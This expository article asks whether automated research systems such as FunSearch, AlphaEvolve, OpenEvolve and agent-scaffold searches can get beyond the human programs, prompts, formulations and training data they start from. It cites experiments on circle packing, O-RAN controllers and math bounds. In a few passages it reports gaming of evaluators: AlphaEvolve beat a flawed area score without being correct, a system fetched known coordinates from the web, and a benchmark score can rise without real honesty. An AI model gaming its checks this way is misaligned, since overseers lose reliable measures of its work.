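# Whether automated AI safety research can get beyond the human work it starts from

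## What automated research starts from and what going beyond it means

In automated research, an AI system proposes solutions to a problem, tests them and uses the results to choose what to try next. People work mainly before and after each run. Since 2023 researchers have used such systems to look for mathematical constructions, faster algorithms, designs for AI agents and ways of training models. Some of these systems now do alignment research, the branch of AI safety that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. The AI company Anthropic counts deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) among the common failures that this research tries to fix.

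Every automated research system starts from human work. People supply a program to improve, a hint about what to try, some papers, a problem statement and a scoring rule, and the language model inside the system was trained on a great deal of human writing. Any of this human work is a seed. Whether automated research can get beyond its seeds depends on which seed is meant and what counts as getting beyond it, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one version of the question for evidence about another. A small geometry puzzle shows how the versions differ.

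### A research loop, step by step

The puzzle is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size. An answer consists of 78 numbers, which give a position (x, y) and a radius r for each circle. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) gives the exact rules. Every circle must lie inside the square, so rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ, and likewise for yᵢ. No two circles may overlap, so (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every pair. The score is r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆.

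A computer can check all this without human judgement, which makes the puzzle a convenient test for program search, also called code evolution. In program search, a language model writes or edits programs, an evaluator scores them, and the system keeps some for further editing.

Two systems from Google DeepMind set the pattern for later ones. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which evolves one short function inside human-written code and draws about a million samples from a fairly small language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), edits whole code files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples because it uses stronger models. OpenEvolve is an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve.

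All of them search for a program that produces the answer, so a candidate in the circle puzzle is a piece of Python code that outputs the 78 numbers. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) reprints the starting program that comes with OpenEvolve. It puts one centre in the middle of the square, eight in a ring at distance 0.3 from the middle and sixteen in an outer ring at distance 0.7. The outer ring extends beyond the square, so the code pulls the stray centres back to 0.01 from the edge, where only a circle of radius 0.01 fits. The layout places only 25 of the 26 centres. The last keeps its default position in a corner, on top of another centre, and both of those circles end up with radius zero. A comment in the code reads "This is a simple pattern - evolution will improve this". A hand calculation from the printed code gives a total radius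 of about 0.96, not the 1.87 that the project's announcement, *OpenEvolve* (2025), reports for the same layout.

From there the loop runs as follows, in AlphaEvolve's version:

1. The system draws a parent program from its archive, plus a few others as inspiration. At the start the archive holds only the ring program.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
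3. The language model proposes an edit, for instance to move the outer ring inward.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the new program, which outputs 78 numbers.
5. The evaluator checks the two rules and returns the sum of the radii, or rejects the packing.
6. The new program goes into the archive with its score, and the system returns to the first step.

*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He et al., 2026) finds the same cycle in all existing systems of this kind. The cycle stops at a time limit, a target score or a maximum number of programs. The systems usually favour high-scoring programs as parents. Many also divide the archive into "islands", groups of programs that evolve separately, so that one early success does not crowd out everything else. FunSearch periodically empties the worse half of its islands and refills them with copies of good programs from the others.

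The output is the best program in the archive and the packing it produces. The radii in AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles added up to 2.635, and the previous record was 2.634.

### Five kinds of seed

A seed is the program, agent design, proof sketch or training method that a run starts from and is meant to improve. The ring program is the most visible seed here.

A research direction is an instruction about which kind of idea to pursue, ranging from a vague theme to one specific proposal. OpenEvolve's prompt for the circle puzzle, reprinted in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026), steers the model towards "an explicit constructor that places each circle in a specific position" and away from iterative search. The default prompt in ShinkaEvolve, another open-source system, does the opposite and includes a suggestion to optimise the radii with a standard numerical library. *Simple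 Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) prints that prompt in full. Someone who ran both systems with their default settings would give them opposite research directions for the same puzzle, quite possibly without noticing.

Both prompts also mention the record of 2.635, and OpenEvolve's adds that dense packings often follow hexagonal patterns. These facts come from the published literature, which people can paste into the prompt or the system can find itself. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that combines web search with program writing. In one run on the 26 circles, it searched for the explicit coordinates of a near-record packing so that the next program could use them directly. A run that found such a file would get an excellent score without discovering anything about packing.

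Another seed is the formulation, which is how a problem is stated for the machine and determines what counts as a candidate solution. It comes with an evaluator, which is the program, proof checker, benchmark or judge that scores each candidate. In the circle puzzle, people chose the square, the number 26 and the sum of the radii rather than, say, the area covered. AlphaEvolve's users also choose whether the system evolves the raw answer, a function that constructs the answer from scratch, or a search algorithm that gets a fixed time budget to improve the best answer so far. Novikov and colleagues found that different choices suit different problems. The formulation and evaluator can take far more human effort than the starting artefact. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, describes a typical initial program as naive, while experts spent many months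 discovering which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions.

The last kind of seed is the human knowledge in the model's training data, which is easy to forget because nobody supplies it when the run starts. A model trained on optimisation textbooks, discussions of hexagonal packing and the manuals of Python's numerical libraries can propose ideas from any of them without a hint in the prompt. A model whose training data ends before May 2025 cannot have memorised AlphaEvolve's packing, but a later model might have, so its "discovery" could be recall.

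Seed dependence is how much the result of a run changes when someone weakens, replaces or removes a seed and holds everything else fixed. It is hard to measure because the other seeds stay in place and they overlap. Suppose a researcher deletes the ring program and starts from a function that returns only zeros. The prompt still mentions hexagons, the evaluator still rewards large radii, and the model can still write rings or grids, perhaps in its first reply. If the final score does not change, the ring program was dispensable given everything else, but this does not show that the run could succeed without human work.

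Overlap can also hide a seed that matters. Suppose the idea of numerical optimisation appears in both the prompt and the training data. Removing it from only one might change nothing, so someone who tested each removal separately would conclude that the idea was unimportant, even if removing both would make the run fail. Two of the five kinds also cannot be removed completely, because the loop cannot choose between programs without an evaluator, and there is no model without training data. Researchers can only substitute a different evaluator or model.

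### Three senses of "beyond"

In the weakest sense, going beyond the seed means scoring higher than it does. This is easy with the ring program. Moving the centre of the misplaced 26th circle from its corner to (0.87, 0.87), in the gap between the inner ring and the opposite corner, raises the total from about 0.96 to about 1.09, or roughly 13 per cent. The program still uses the same two-ring layout. A run could make hundreds of similar edits, such as pulling the outer ring inward, trying nine circles where there were eight, or tuning the distances. The score could keep climbing while every program in the archive remained a variant of the layout that a person wrote.

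In a stronger sense, going beyond the starting work means using a method from a different family, where a family is a group of methods that share one core idea. The ring program and its tuned versions fix the centres by a geometric rule and then give each circle whatever room is left. A program from another family treats all 78 numbers as unknowns and uses a numerical optimiser to adjust them together until no small change raises the total. It may still use rings as a first guess, but they no longer determine the answer.

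The run in *OpenEvolve* did make this change, but its human operators had revised the prompt partway through to suggest optimisation techniques. The final program therefore belongs to a different family from the starting artefact, but it does just what the research direction proposed. Numerical optimisers are textbook material, so the program did not go beyond the training data either. A claim that a run went beyond "its starting point" means little unless it specifies which seed the run is being compared with.

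Family boundaries are also partly a matter of judgement. One reader might count a move from rings to a grid as a new family, while another might put both under "place the centres by formula". The number of new families depends on how narrowly one defines a family, and it is better to settle that definition before looking at the results.

In the strongest sense, going beyond the starting work means producing a new question or concept. For the circles, that might be a proof that no packing can exceed a certain total, an explanation of why some of the best packings are lopsided, or a reason to care about some quantity other than the sum of the radii. The loop can't use any of these, because its evaluator accepts only 78 numbers. It would treat a program that printed a correct proof of an upper bound like one that had crashed. People might still find a new concept by reading the evolved programs,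 but then they would have done that part of the research themselves. The limit here comes from how the problem is formulated, so a more capable model in the same loop would face it too.

A run can go beyond its starting point in one of the later senses without first doing so in the earlier ones. The first program from a new family can easily score worse than a well-tuned program from the old one. A system that picks parents mainly by score may then drop the new idea before improving it.

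### Needing a seed and being limited by it

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both need an initial program, but they need very little from it. According to Novikov and colleagues, the program must be complete but can be as crude as a set of one-line functions that return constants. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the documentation for the commercial version, is somewhat stricter and requires code that already works correctly and only has to perform better. The initial program is needed mostly so that the evaluator has something to run. If a search began with a constant and ended with a program that shared no lines with the original, it would have needed its initial program without being limited by it.

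A seed limits a run when, even after a long search, the final score still depends on the quality of the starting program or the final method stays in the same family. One way to test for this is to start some runs from a good program and others from a bad one. If they all finish in the same place, the starting program did little more than get them going, but if the gap persists, it limited them. A seed can also limit a model that didn't need it. A model that could have solved the puzzle from a blank file may spend its whole budget adjusting rings once it has the ring program in its prompt.

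Some limits are deliberate. FunSearch's users can write a skeleton, a fixed frame of code that the model cannot change, and let the system evolve only the function at its centre. Romera-Paredes and colleagues grant that this may restrict which programs the search can find, but they use skeletons because results improve overall when the model doesn't waste attempts rebuilding structure that people already know. So a limit can help, at least when good solutions exist within it. The model can completely rewrite an ordinary starting artefact, so a stronger model or a more varied archive might get away from it, whereas only a person can change a skeleton.

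These distinctions matter for how much human work automation could replace in alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. If that is the main bottleneck, then automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little or no human help, would be valuable even if they only raised scores within directions that people chose. If alignment instead needs methods or concepts that nobody has thought of yet, agents that stay within their seeds would leave the hardest part to people. Progress in alignment is also harder to measure than progress on the circle puzzle, where the sum of the radii is the goal itself. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and points to benchmarks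 and auditing tools that quantify particular failures, but an agent can improve a model's score on a sycophancy benchmark without making the model more honest.

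## Experiments that change the starting program or the problem statement

Researchers who study program search rarely rerun a search from a different starting program, because they usually want to show that a new system works. The exceptions cover circle packing, other mathematical problems and the control of a mobile network. In these experiments, a starting program sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, depending largely on the information it contained. On one problem, changing the formulation improved the result far more than further search did.

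### A better starting program with worse results

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the 26-circle puzzle from two starting programs: the ring program and a deliberately uninformative one that put tiny circles in fixed positions. All three runs that started from the tiny circles reached 2.63598, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. Two of the three runs that started from the ring program ended with worse packings.

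So the program with the higher initial score led to lower final scores. Small edits to the ring program, such as changing the outer ring's radius, keep raising its score, so selection by score can favor them over a rough first version of a better idea. The model may also keep editing the layout in its prompt. The tiny-circle program has no layout worth keeping, and almost any valid program outscores it, so the model's first serious attempt can become the ancestor of every later program. Gideoni and colleagues say that the ring program's domain knowledge can bias the search "down a bad trajectory", but we can't tell from final scores alone which of these mechanisms was responsible.

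In these runs ShinkaEvolve had a short prompt with little beyond the rules of the puzzle. When the experimenters combined the ring program with ShinkaEvolve's original prompt, which describes typical good and bad packings, all three runs reached 2.63598 again. So the ring program held the search back only when the model had no advice about where else to look. The experimenters report no runs that combine the tiny circles with the longer prompt, so it is unclear whether the advice also helps when the starting program doesn't hold the search back.

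The ring program also contains a useful function, which computes radii for given centres. Once the centres are fixed, the puzzle's rules put only linear constraints on the radii, so standard software can solve for them exactly. A program that uses this function has to search over only the centres' 52 coordinates instead of all 78 numbers. Gideoni and colleagues put a function of this kind into the prompt of a much simpler method, which asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The method's result rose from 2.632 to 2.63598. The human program's rings were probably harmful and its radii function helpful.

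Three runs per condition is very few. If the starting program made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded by luck, there would still be a one in five chance of the successes splitting three to one in favour of the tiny circles. The result makes it plausible that a good starting program can hurt, but doesn't show how often it does.

### A bad program with useful information in it

The mobile-network experiment is larger and supports the opposite conclusion. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) used program search to write controllers for an open radio access network (O-RAN), a type of mobile network whose radio equipment takes instructions from outside software. In their simulation, the controller gives each of four services a share of a cell's capacity and leaves the rest to ordinary traffic. Each service has a promised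 speed, but its reception varies. Even with perfect reception, keeping all four promises would take 80 per cent of the capacity, and the rules allow the four services only 70 per cent, so the controller has to keep choosing which promises to break.

A candidate is a Python function that returns four shares. Its score in an episode rises with each promise kept and with the speed of ordinary traffic, and falls with each promise broken and each change of the shares. During the search, each candidate ran in 16 simulated episodes and received the lowest of its 16 scores. Afterwards the experimenters tested each winner on 200 held-out episodes, which were not used in the search.

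The experiment had seven conditions with ten runs each, and each run was limited to 64 proposals from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In the prompting-only condition, the model wrote 64 programs independently and the researchers kept the best one. Evolution from scratch began with 16 such programs, and the model then made twelve rounds of four edits to the highest scorers. The other five conditions did the same but added one fixed program to the initial pool.

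| Condition | Search score of the fixed program | Held-out score (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | none | 0.158 ± 0.160 |
| Evolution from scratch | none | 0.327 ± 0.192 |
| Evolution from a fixed-threshold rule | −0.048 | 0.529 ± 0.219 |
| Evolution from a greedy program | 0.204 | 0.608 ± 0.081 |
| Evolution from a "prompting" program | 0.297 | 0.436 ± 0.104 |
| Evolution from an expert's rule | 0.541 | 0.677 ± 0.045 |
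| Evolution from an earlier evolved "champion" | 0.678 | 0.712 ± 0.007 |

For comparison, the expert's rule without evolution scored 0.613 on the held-out episodes, and a reference policy with access to the true state of the radio channels scored 1.052.

Starting from any of the fixed programs gave better results than evolution from scratch, which on average stayed far below the expert's rule. Runs that started from the expert's rule improved on it by 0.064, more than four times the standard error of that gain. But a higher starting score did not reliably lead to a higher final one. The greedy program started below the "prompting" program and finished well above it. The greedy program is also much shorter (40 lines against 134), and the two differ in structure and in the knowledge they contain, so Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari don't claim to know which difference mattered.

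The fixed-threshold rule scores about zero, yet adding it to the pool raised the average result from 0.327 to 0.529. The rule contains the formula that converts reception quality into speed per unit of capacity. The prompt omits this formula, so a search from scratch has to guess it. One evolved controller, which the paper prints in full, uses the rule's four reception thresholds and every constant of its formula unchanged. Another controller, evolved from the "prompting" program, used a speed of 12 megabits per second per unit of capacity in good reception, although the simulator's maximum is 2.39. When the experimenters corrected only that coefficient by hand, the controller's search score rose from 0.32 to 0.73, above the champion's 0.68.

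The starting program may therefore have helped because it supplied the formula, which the prompt left out. If the prompt had included the formula, evolution from scratch might have done about as well as evolution from the fixed-threshold rule. Nobody has run that comparison. The gap between those two conditions is also only a little over twice its standard error, and the results of their individual runs must overlap a good deal.

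The wording of the problem also influenced which idea the model tried. In a simpler version with one guaranteed service, the best response to very bad reception is to give up on the guarantee and release the capacity. When the prompt stated the facts about reception confidently, 13 of 20 first programs included some rule for releasing capacity, compared with 3 of 20 when it hedged the same facts. No wording produced a rule with the threshold in the right place, and none of 144 programs from prompting alone beat the best fixed split of capacity, which scored 0.9300. Evolution then made the idea work, finding a controller that scored 0.9398.

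### Starting programs written by machines

If starting programs help mainly because of what they contain, a machine might be able to supply them. The champion program in the O-RAN study came from an earlier evolutionary run, and it led to the best and most consistent results. But the search barely improved it, raising its average search score only from 0.678 to 0.681. Most of the work had happened in the earlier run, which the budget of 64 proposals doesn't count. That run may also have drawn on human work, unless it began from scratch. Whether a machine wrote the starting program seems to predict little about the result, since the "prompting" program, which apparently came from prompting a model without evolution, led to the worst result of the five.

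Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TurboEvolve*, went further and built a pool of machine-made seeds from programs collected automatically in earlier runs. Their system extends OpenEvolve by asking the model for several different programs in one call, and for more when progress stalls. They compared ways of distributing the seeds over the islands of the archive. One assigned them at random, and another grouped them by code similarity and gave each island its own cluster. The most elaborate also copied some of the strongest programs from other clusters into each island while protecting the island's own best.

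With the full pool, how the seed programs were distributed made little difference, because the best seeds were already so good that the runs could only refine them. After the experimenters removed the top 20 per cent of the pool, clustering with some sharing led to better final scores than random distribution. This suggests that a varied set of mediocre programs is more useful when the system keeps different approaches apart for a while.

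The experiment can't show whether machine-made seeds can replace human ones, because every condition drew on the same machine-made pool. It also covered only one mathematical problem. A proper test would give some runs a human program and others a machine-made one, and would count the resources used to produce both. On circle packing, machine-made seeds may already be able to replace human ones, though in a rather trivial way. A search that succeeds from tiny circles needs no human layout, so a machine could presumably write the starting program too. For the O-RAN controller, a machine would first have to learn the missing formula, perhaps by measuring speeds in the simulator.

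### Sampling without a search

Gideoni and colleagues also tested how much evolutionary search contributes. They took nine mathematical problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper and gave each method $20 per problem. Their simplest method, independent sampling, sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. It has no starting program, no parents and no selection. Sequential sampling is slightly more complex. It generates a batch of 20 programs, shows the model three randomly chosen ones that ran without errors, along with their scores, and asks for the next batch.

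Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and lost on three. Independent sampling beat it on two and lost on five. On the other two problems, all the methods reached the same value to the reported precision. For problems like these, the model, the prompt and the evaluator largely determine what a short search finds, and a starting program or a sophisticated archive adds little.

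ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so luck could have decided several of the comparisons. It used some cheaper models, while the two sampling methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also started from a minimal program and prompt, which made the comparison fair, but people who use such systems in practice usually provide more.

The results also fall well short of the record on the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size, here in eleven dimensions. Both sampling methods reached 438 with $20 of sampling from a bare problem statement, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. The record, built on a long line of human work, was 592 before AlphaEvolve raised it to 593, probably on a much larger budget. Gideoni and colleagues note that the models tend to write down the spheres directly and, at least in their first answers, do not try to extend known constructions.

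### Changing what counts as a solution

When every method reaches the same value, that value may be the true optimum or only the best that the formulation allows. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on the uncertainty inequality, one of the two problems on which all methods had tied.

The problem concerns an even function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Neither function may be positive at zero. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. A(f) and A(f̂) can't both be very small, so there is a positive constant C such that A(f) · A(f̂) ≥ C for every such f. Mathematicians want to know the largest such C. The product for any particular f is an upper bound on that value, and the aim of a search is to find functions that make this bound as low as possible.

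No program can search all functions, so people choose a family. The family that AlphaEvolve used comes from a 2017 paper by the mathematicians Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger:

f(x) = (α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)) · e^(−πx²), with z = √(2π) · x.

Here H₀, H₄ and so on are Hermite polynomials, a standard sequence. Every function in this family equals its own Fourier transform, so the bound is A(f)², and the condition f(0) = 0 satisfies the requirement at zero. That leaves only three coefficients to choose. The 2017 paper had reached 0.3523 this way. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3521.

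Gideoni and colleagues then extended the sum from α₃ to α₇, which admits more functions, and rescaled the polynomials so that the larger numbers caused fewer rounding problems. With the same $20 budget, all three of their methods reached 0.3482. The reformulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, roughly twenty times the 0.0002 that AlphaEvolve gained by searching within the old family. That family had only three numbers to choose, so there was probably little left for even a more capable search to find.

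The new value is not a record either. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports applying AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, including this one, and describes another formulation that mathematicians had already used. This formulation builds f from Laguerre polynomials, a different standard sequence, and specifies the points where f touches zero without crossing it.

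| Formulation | Best human bound | Best bound from program search or sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hermite polynomials, up to α₃ | 0.3523 | 0.3521 |
| Hermite polynomials, up to α₇ | none reported | 0.3482 |
| Laguerre polynomials with chosen double roots | 0.3283 | 0.3216 |
| Unpublished human work | 0.3102 | none reported |

Program search improved on the human result in both formulations where the table allows a comparison, but changing the formulation produced the larger drops. The Laguerre version may be unable to reach the best human value. Georgiev and colleagues say that the optimal function behind that value does not appear to be analytic (smooth enough for a power series to describe it), and that AlphaEvolve might need a different set-up to find it.

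The search method can still matter. Yang and colleagues worked on the same inequality and reached bounds as low as 0.3288, so their evaluator probably accepts a wider class of functions than the one that produced 0.3482. In their setting, with Gemini 3 Flash and about 800 programs per run, TurboEvolve averaged 0.3306, while a version that requested the same programs in separate calls averaged 0.3474. The model mattered as well, since TurboEvolve averaged only 0.3536 with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The formulation limits what a run can achieve, and every method reaches that limit if the space is small, but a better search or a better model gets closer to it if the space is large.

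People did the reformulating in all these cases. Gideoni and colleagues argue that a program could in principle invent a new formulation and check that it is valid, but they know of no system that has done so in practice. For example, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to find graphs with as few triangles as possible for each density of edges, and scored the results by the area under straight lines drawn between the data points. AlphaEvolve soon achieved an area smaller than the true minimum, because the real curve bulges above such lines and well-placed points could leave out the area of the bulges. The mathematicians replaced the straight lines with a valid bound, and the search then converged to the correct curve.

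Sometimes a search's output leads people to change the question. In a problem about polynomials, the same team believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants made a certain inequality true, and they used AlphaEvolve to confirm it. Its best polynomials suggested that the inequality held for a slightly larger set of pairs. It was the mathematicians who studied these polynomials, realized they had overlooked a consequence of the requirement that the roots add up to zero, and proposed two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

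### What expert hints add

A hint changes only what the model knows or tries, not the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" when the user was an expert in the problem, and that insightful advice in the prompt nearly always led to significantly better results. They also observed that AlphaEvolve makes as much use of the advice as it can while keeping its gist. They describe results both with and without a hint for a few of the 67 problems.

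In the Erdős discrepancy problem, the goal is to write the longest possible sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every step size d, the running total of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2. Without guidance, AlphaEvolve reached a length of about 200 before progress slowed. A new run, with the advice to try a function that is multiplicative or nearly so, reached 380 in the same time. (In a multiplicative sequence, the terms at positions m and n determine the term at position mn whenever m and n share no factor.) No strictly multiplicative sequence can be longer than 344, so the new run went somewhat beyond strictly multiplicative sequences. Its result was still far short of the optimum of 1,160, which people had already found by other means.

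A hint can work without naming a method. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. In a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only on the order of q log q points. The mathematicians then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without explaining how. It immediately found sets that left out on that order of points, and eventually matched the known construction to leading order. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is an increase from about 94,000 omitted points to about a million. The target may have made the model recall a construction from its training data, or it may only have kept the model from stopping at a weaker result. The experiment can't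 distinguish between these explanations.

The AlphaEvolve team also gave the system hints as code, for example in the search for difference bases. A difference basis is a set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The standard score is the square of the set's size, divided by n, and lower is better. On its own, AlphaEvolve did not beat the record of 2.6571. After the team gave it code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction, it reached 2.6390, a new record at the time.

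Advice can also limit a search, much as the ring program did. The best constant for one classical inequality is 1.5675, but AlphaEvolve stopped at 1.5 when asked for a general construction. With hints drawn from a published example, it reached about 1.533, and its sequences were essentially variations on those hints. For the task of splitting a factorial into large factors, the team let AlphaEvolve use a mathematician's existing program, either as a fixed tool or as code it could rewrite. The choice made little difference, and in both cases AlphaEvolve called the program only once, to get a good first split. It improved on the program's results for 20 of the factorials tested, and ten of the improved results were optimal.

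Human advice is not always necessary. AlphaEvolve had no hints when it raised the best known bound from 1.0598 to 1.1219 on a problem that compares how many different sums and differences a set of integers can produce. On a closely related problem, also without hints, it reached only about 1.21 and missed a known construction that gives 1.2715. The team's overall judgement in 2025 was that AlphaEvolve excels when the right combination of standard ideas exists but nobody has had the time to find it.

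AlphaEvolve can sometimes find the relevant mathematics even when the problem statement leaves out most of the information about it. In one test, the team hid the subject of the classic puzzle about stacking blocks over the edge of a table and gave AlphaEvolve only an unexplained scoring function. It found the textbook solution in terms of harmonic numbers within a few iterations. In another test, the team said only that a hidden score was related to number theory, and AlphaEvolve still identified the Möbius function, a standard tool for studying prime numbers, as important. AlphaEvolve may have worked out the block-stacking answer from the scoring code, since its explanation derives the formula step by step. But the number theory test suggests that the model's training data can supply a research direction even when the prompt does not.

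These comparisons are weaker evidence than the O-RAN study. For the Nikodym and discrepancy problems, Georgiev and colleagues describe one experiment without the hint and one with it, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The hints also came from people who often knew the best answer already. The comparisons therefore show how much a correct hint helps, but an expert working on an open problem will sometimes give advice that doesn't help. The team also became better at writing prompts as the project went on, so the effects of experience with AlphaEvolve and expertise in the subject are hard to separate.

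### The price of more runs

Some of the samples are small because runs are expensive. Running ShinkaEvolve and the two sampling methods cost Gideoni and colleagues more than $70 per problem, which is why they ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each. Settling the circle-packing question would be affordable, though. Suppose one starting program leads to the best packing in 90 per cent of runs and another in 50 per cent. About 20 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference, and at $20 a run, all 40 would cost $800.

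Newer systems make this even cheaper. Yang and colleagues report that evaluating 800 circle-packing programs with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $22.51 with OpenEvolve and $1.12 with TurboEvolve. At the lower price, the same 40 runs would cost about $45. Georgiev and colleagues repeated one experiment up to 100 times to measure the effect of more parallel computing. On that problem, a cheap model could beat the published bound for a few dollars.

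Cheap models may give a different answer from stronger ones. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari chose a small model because their comparison needed thousands of candidate programs, but a stronger model might have guessed the missing formula or coped better without an expert's rule. Georgiev and colleagues found that their cheap model never produced the most elaborate Nikodym sets. An experiment with many runs of a cheap model can therefore measure seed dependence precisely for that model but overstate it for the models researchers would use on hard problems.

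## Searches for better agent designs

A scaffold, also called a harness, is the code around a language model that prompts it, gives it tools and combines its answers. Since a scaffold is a program, researchers can use program search to try to improve it. A language model called the "meta-agent" writes new scaffolds, and each scaffold's score is its success rate on validation tasks. At the end, researchers test the highest-scoring scaffold on held-out tasks. Gideoni and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one scaffold at $1 to $10, so a search usually covers only a few dozen designs.

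The simple human design to beat is majority voting, which means sampling k answers to the same question from a model and taking the most common one. It works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model solves a problem in 40 per cent of attempts and its errors are spread over many different answers, the right answer will nearly always win the vote when k is large.

### Seven human designs and an empty archive

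Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, introduced an algorithm called Meta Agent Search. For four question-answering benchmarks, they filled its starting archive with seven designs from the research literature:

- Chain-of-Thought asks the model to reason step by step.
- Self-Consistency samples five such answers and combines them, for instance by majority vote.
- Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its answer.
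- LLM Debate has several copies of the model argue in different roles.
- Step-back Abstraction asks for the underlying principles before the answer.
- Role Assignment picks an expert persona for each question.
- Quality-Diversity collects deliberately different answers before combining them.

People also wrote a framework of under 100 lines, so the meta-agent only had to write one function that takes a task and returns an answer. In each of 30 rounds, GPT-4o proposed an idea, coded it, checked it twice for novelty and fixed any errors. The cheaper GPT-3.5 answered the questions.

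The meta-agent mostly combined techniques from the human designs. On ARC, a benchmark of visual grid puzzles, the best agent writes five solutions, collects comments on each from a simulated human and three simulated experts, revises each solution three times and merges the best three. Sampling, criticism, revision and roles all appear in the human designs. The agent solved 13.7 per cent of the test puzzles, against 8.0 per cent for Self-Consistency, but it makes up to 41 model calls per puzzle, by a count from its printed code, while Self-Consistency samples five answers.

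Hu and colleagues also ran the search from an empty archive, one of the few direct tests of how much the results of agent design searches depend on the designs they start from. The table gives held-out scores.

| Benchmark | Best of the seven human designs | Search from an empty archive | Search from the seven designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 73.9 | 79.4 |
| Math | 39.0 | 67.5 | 53.4 |
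| Multi-task questions | 65.9 | 68.5 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 32.7 | 34.6 |

The search also worked without the seven human designs. Including them seems to have improved results in reading and worsened them in math, where Hu and colleagues suspect that the search explored more broadly without them. The differences in the other two areas are within the margin of error. GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of several of the seven designs, though.

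Luck may also explain much of the math result, because the reported error margins account only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between searches. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) followed the same set-up closely and ran each search three times. Its version of the original method averaged 41.2 in math, far below the original result of 53.4.

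They mainly asked whether the meta-agent learns from its own earlier designs. They showed it every design so far (as in the original method), only the seven human designs, or the seven best designs so far. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the best human design scored 49.0 on held-out questions. Searches that showed every design reached 52.2, those that showed only the human designs reached 55.9, and those that showed the best seven reached 55.2.

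Showing the meta-agent a growing list of past designs was therefore worse than showing it none. El and colleagues conclude that showing it a selection of good designs helps, and this did raise the average quality of designs during the search. On held-out questions, however, thirty rounds of building on earlier designs did no better than thirty separate attempts to improve on the same seven human designs. The designs also tended to succeed on the same questions, especially when the meta-agent saw the seven best designs. A searched design repaid its cost on only two of the benchmarks, and that took about 15,000 questions.

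### How noise looks like progress

Gideoni and colleagues, whose sampling methods had matched program search on many mathematical bounds, ran a similar comparison for scaffolds. They compared Meta Agent Search, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling of 50 scaffolds on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions a year in their data. They used the 2024 questions for selection and the 2025 questions for testing. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, answered each question three times, giving 90 answers per scaffold, and each scaffold could use at most ten model calls per question.

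All the searched designs lost more than 10 percentage points between the 2024 and 2025 questions. Majority voting lost about 5 points, probably because the 2025 questions were harder. No searched design beat majority voting on the test.

Chance can produce the extra loss. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes more than 60 evaluations of each question to reduce the standard deviation of a five-answer vote's measured accuracy to 0.5 points. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluations, so with three evaluations it is at least 0.5 × √(60/3), or about 2.2 points. If a search tries 50 equally good scaffolds and the noise is normally distributed, the highest score will be on average 2.25 standard deviations above the true accuracy, so the winner will look about 5 points better than it is.

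By the same arithmetic, even if nothing improved, the best score so far would appear to show progress, standing about 3.4 points above the truth after ten scaffolds and 5 points above it after fifty. In an evolutionary search, a scaffold that scored well by luck also becomes a parent, so later designs inherit features that never helped. When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the selected scaffolds ten times per question, the scores fell even on the 2024 questions, as this explanation predicts. ShinkaEvolve's apparent difference from independent sampling also disappeared.

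One remedy that takes little compute is an evaluation cascade, which tests every scaffold on a small sample and retests the promising ones on a larger one. Independent sampling with a cascade found a scaffold whose performance carried over to the 2025 questions. That scaffold tied with a majority vote over ten answers.

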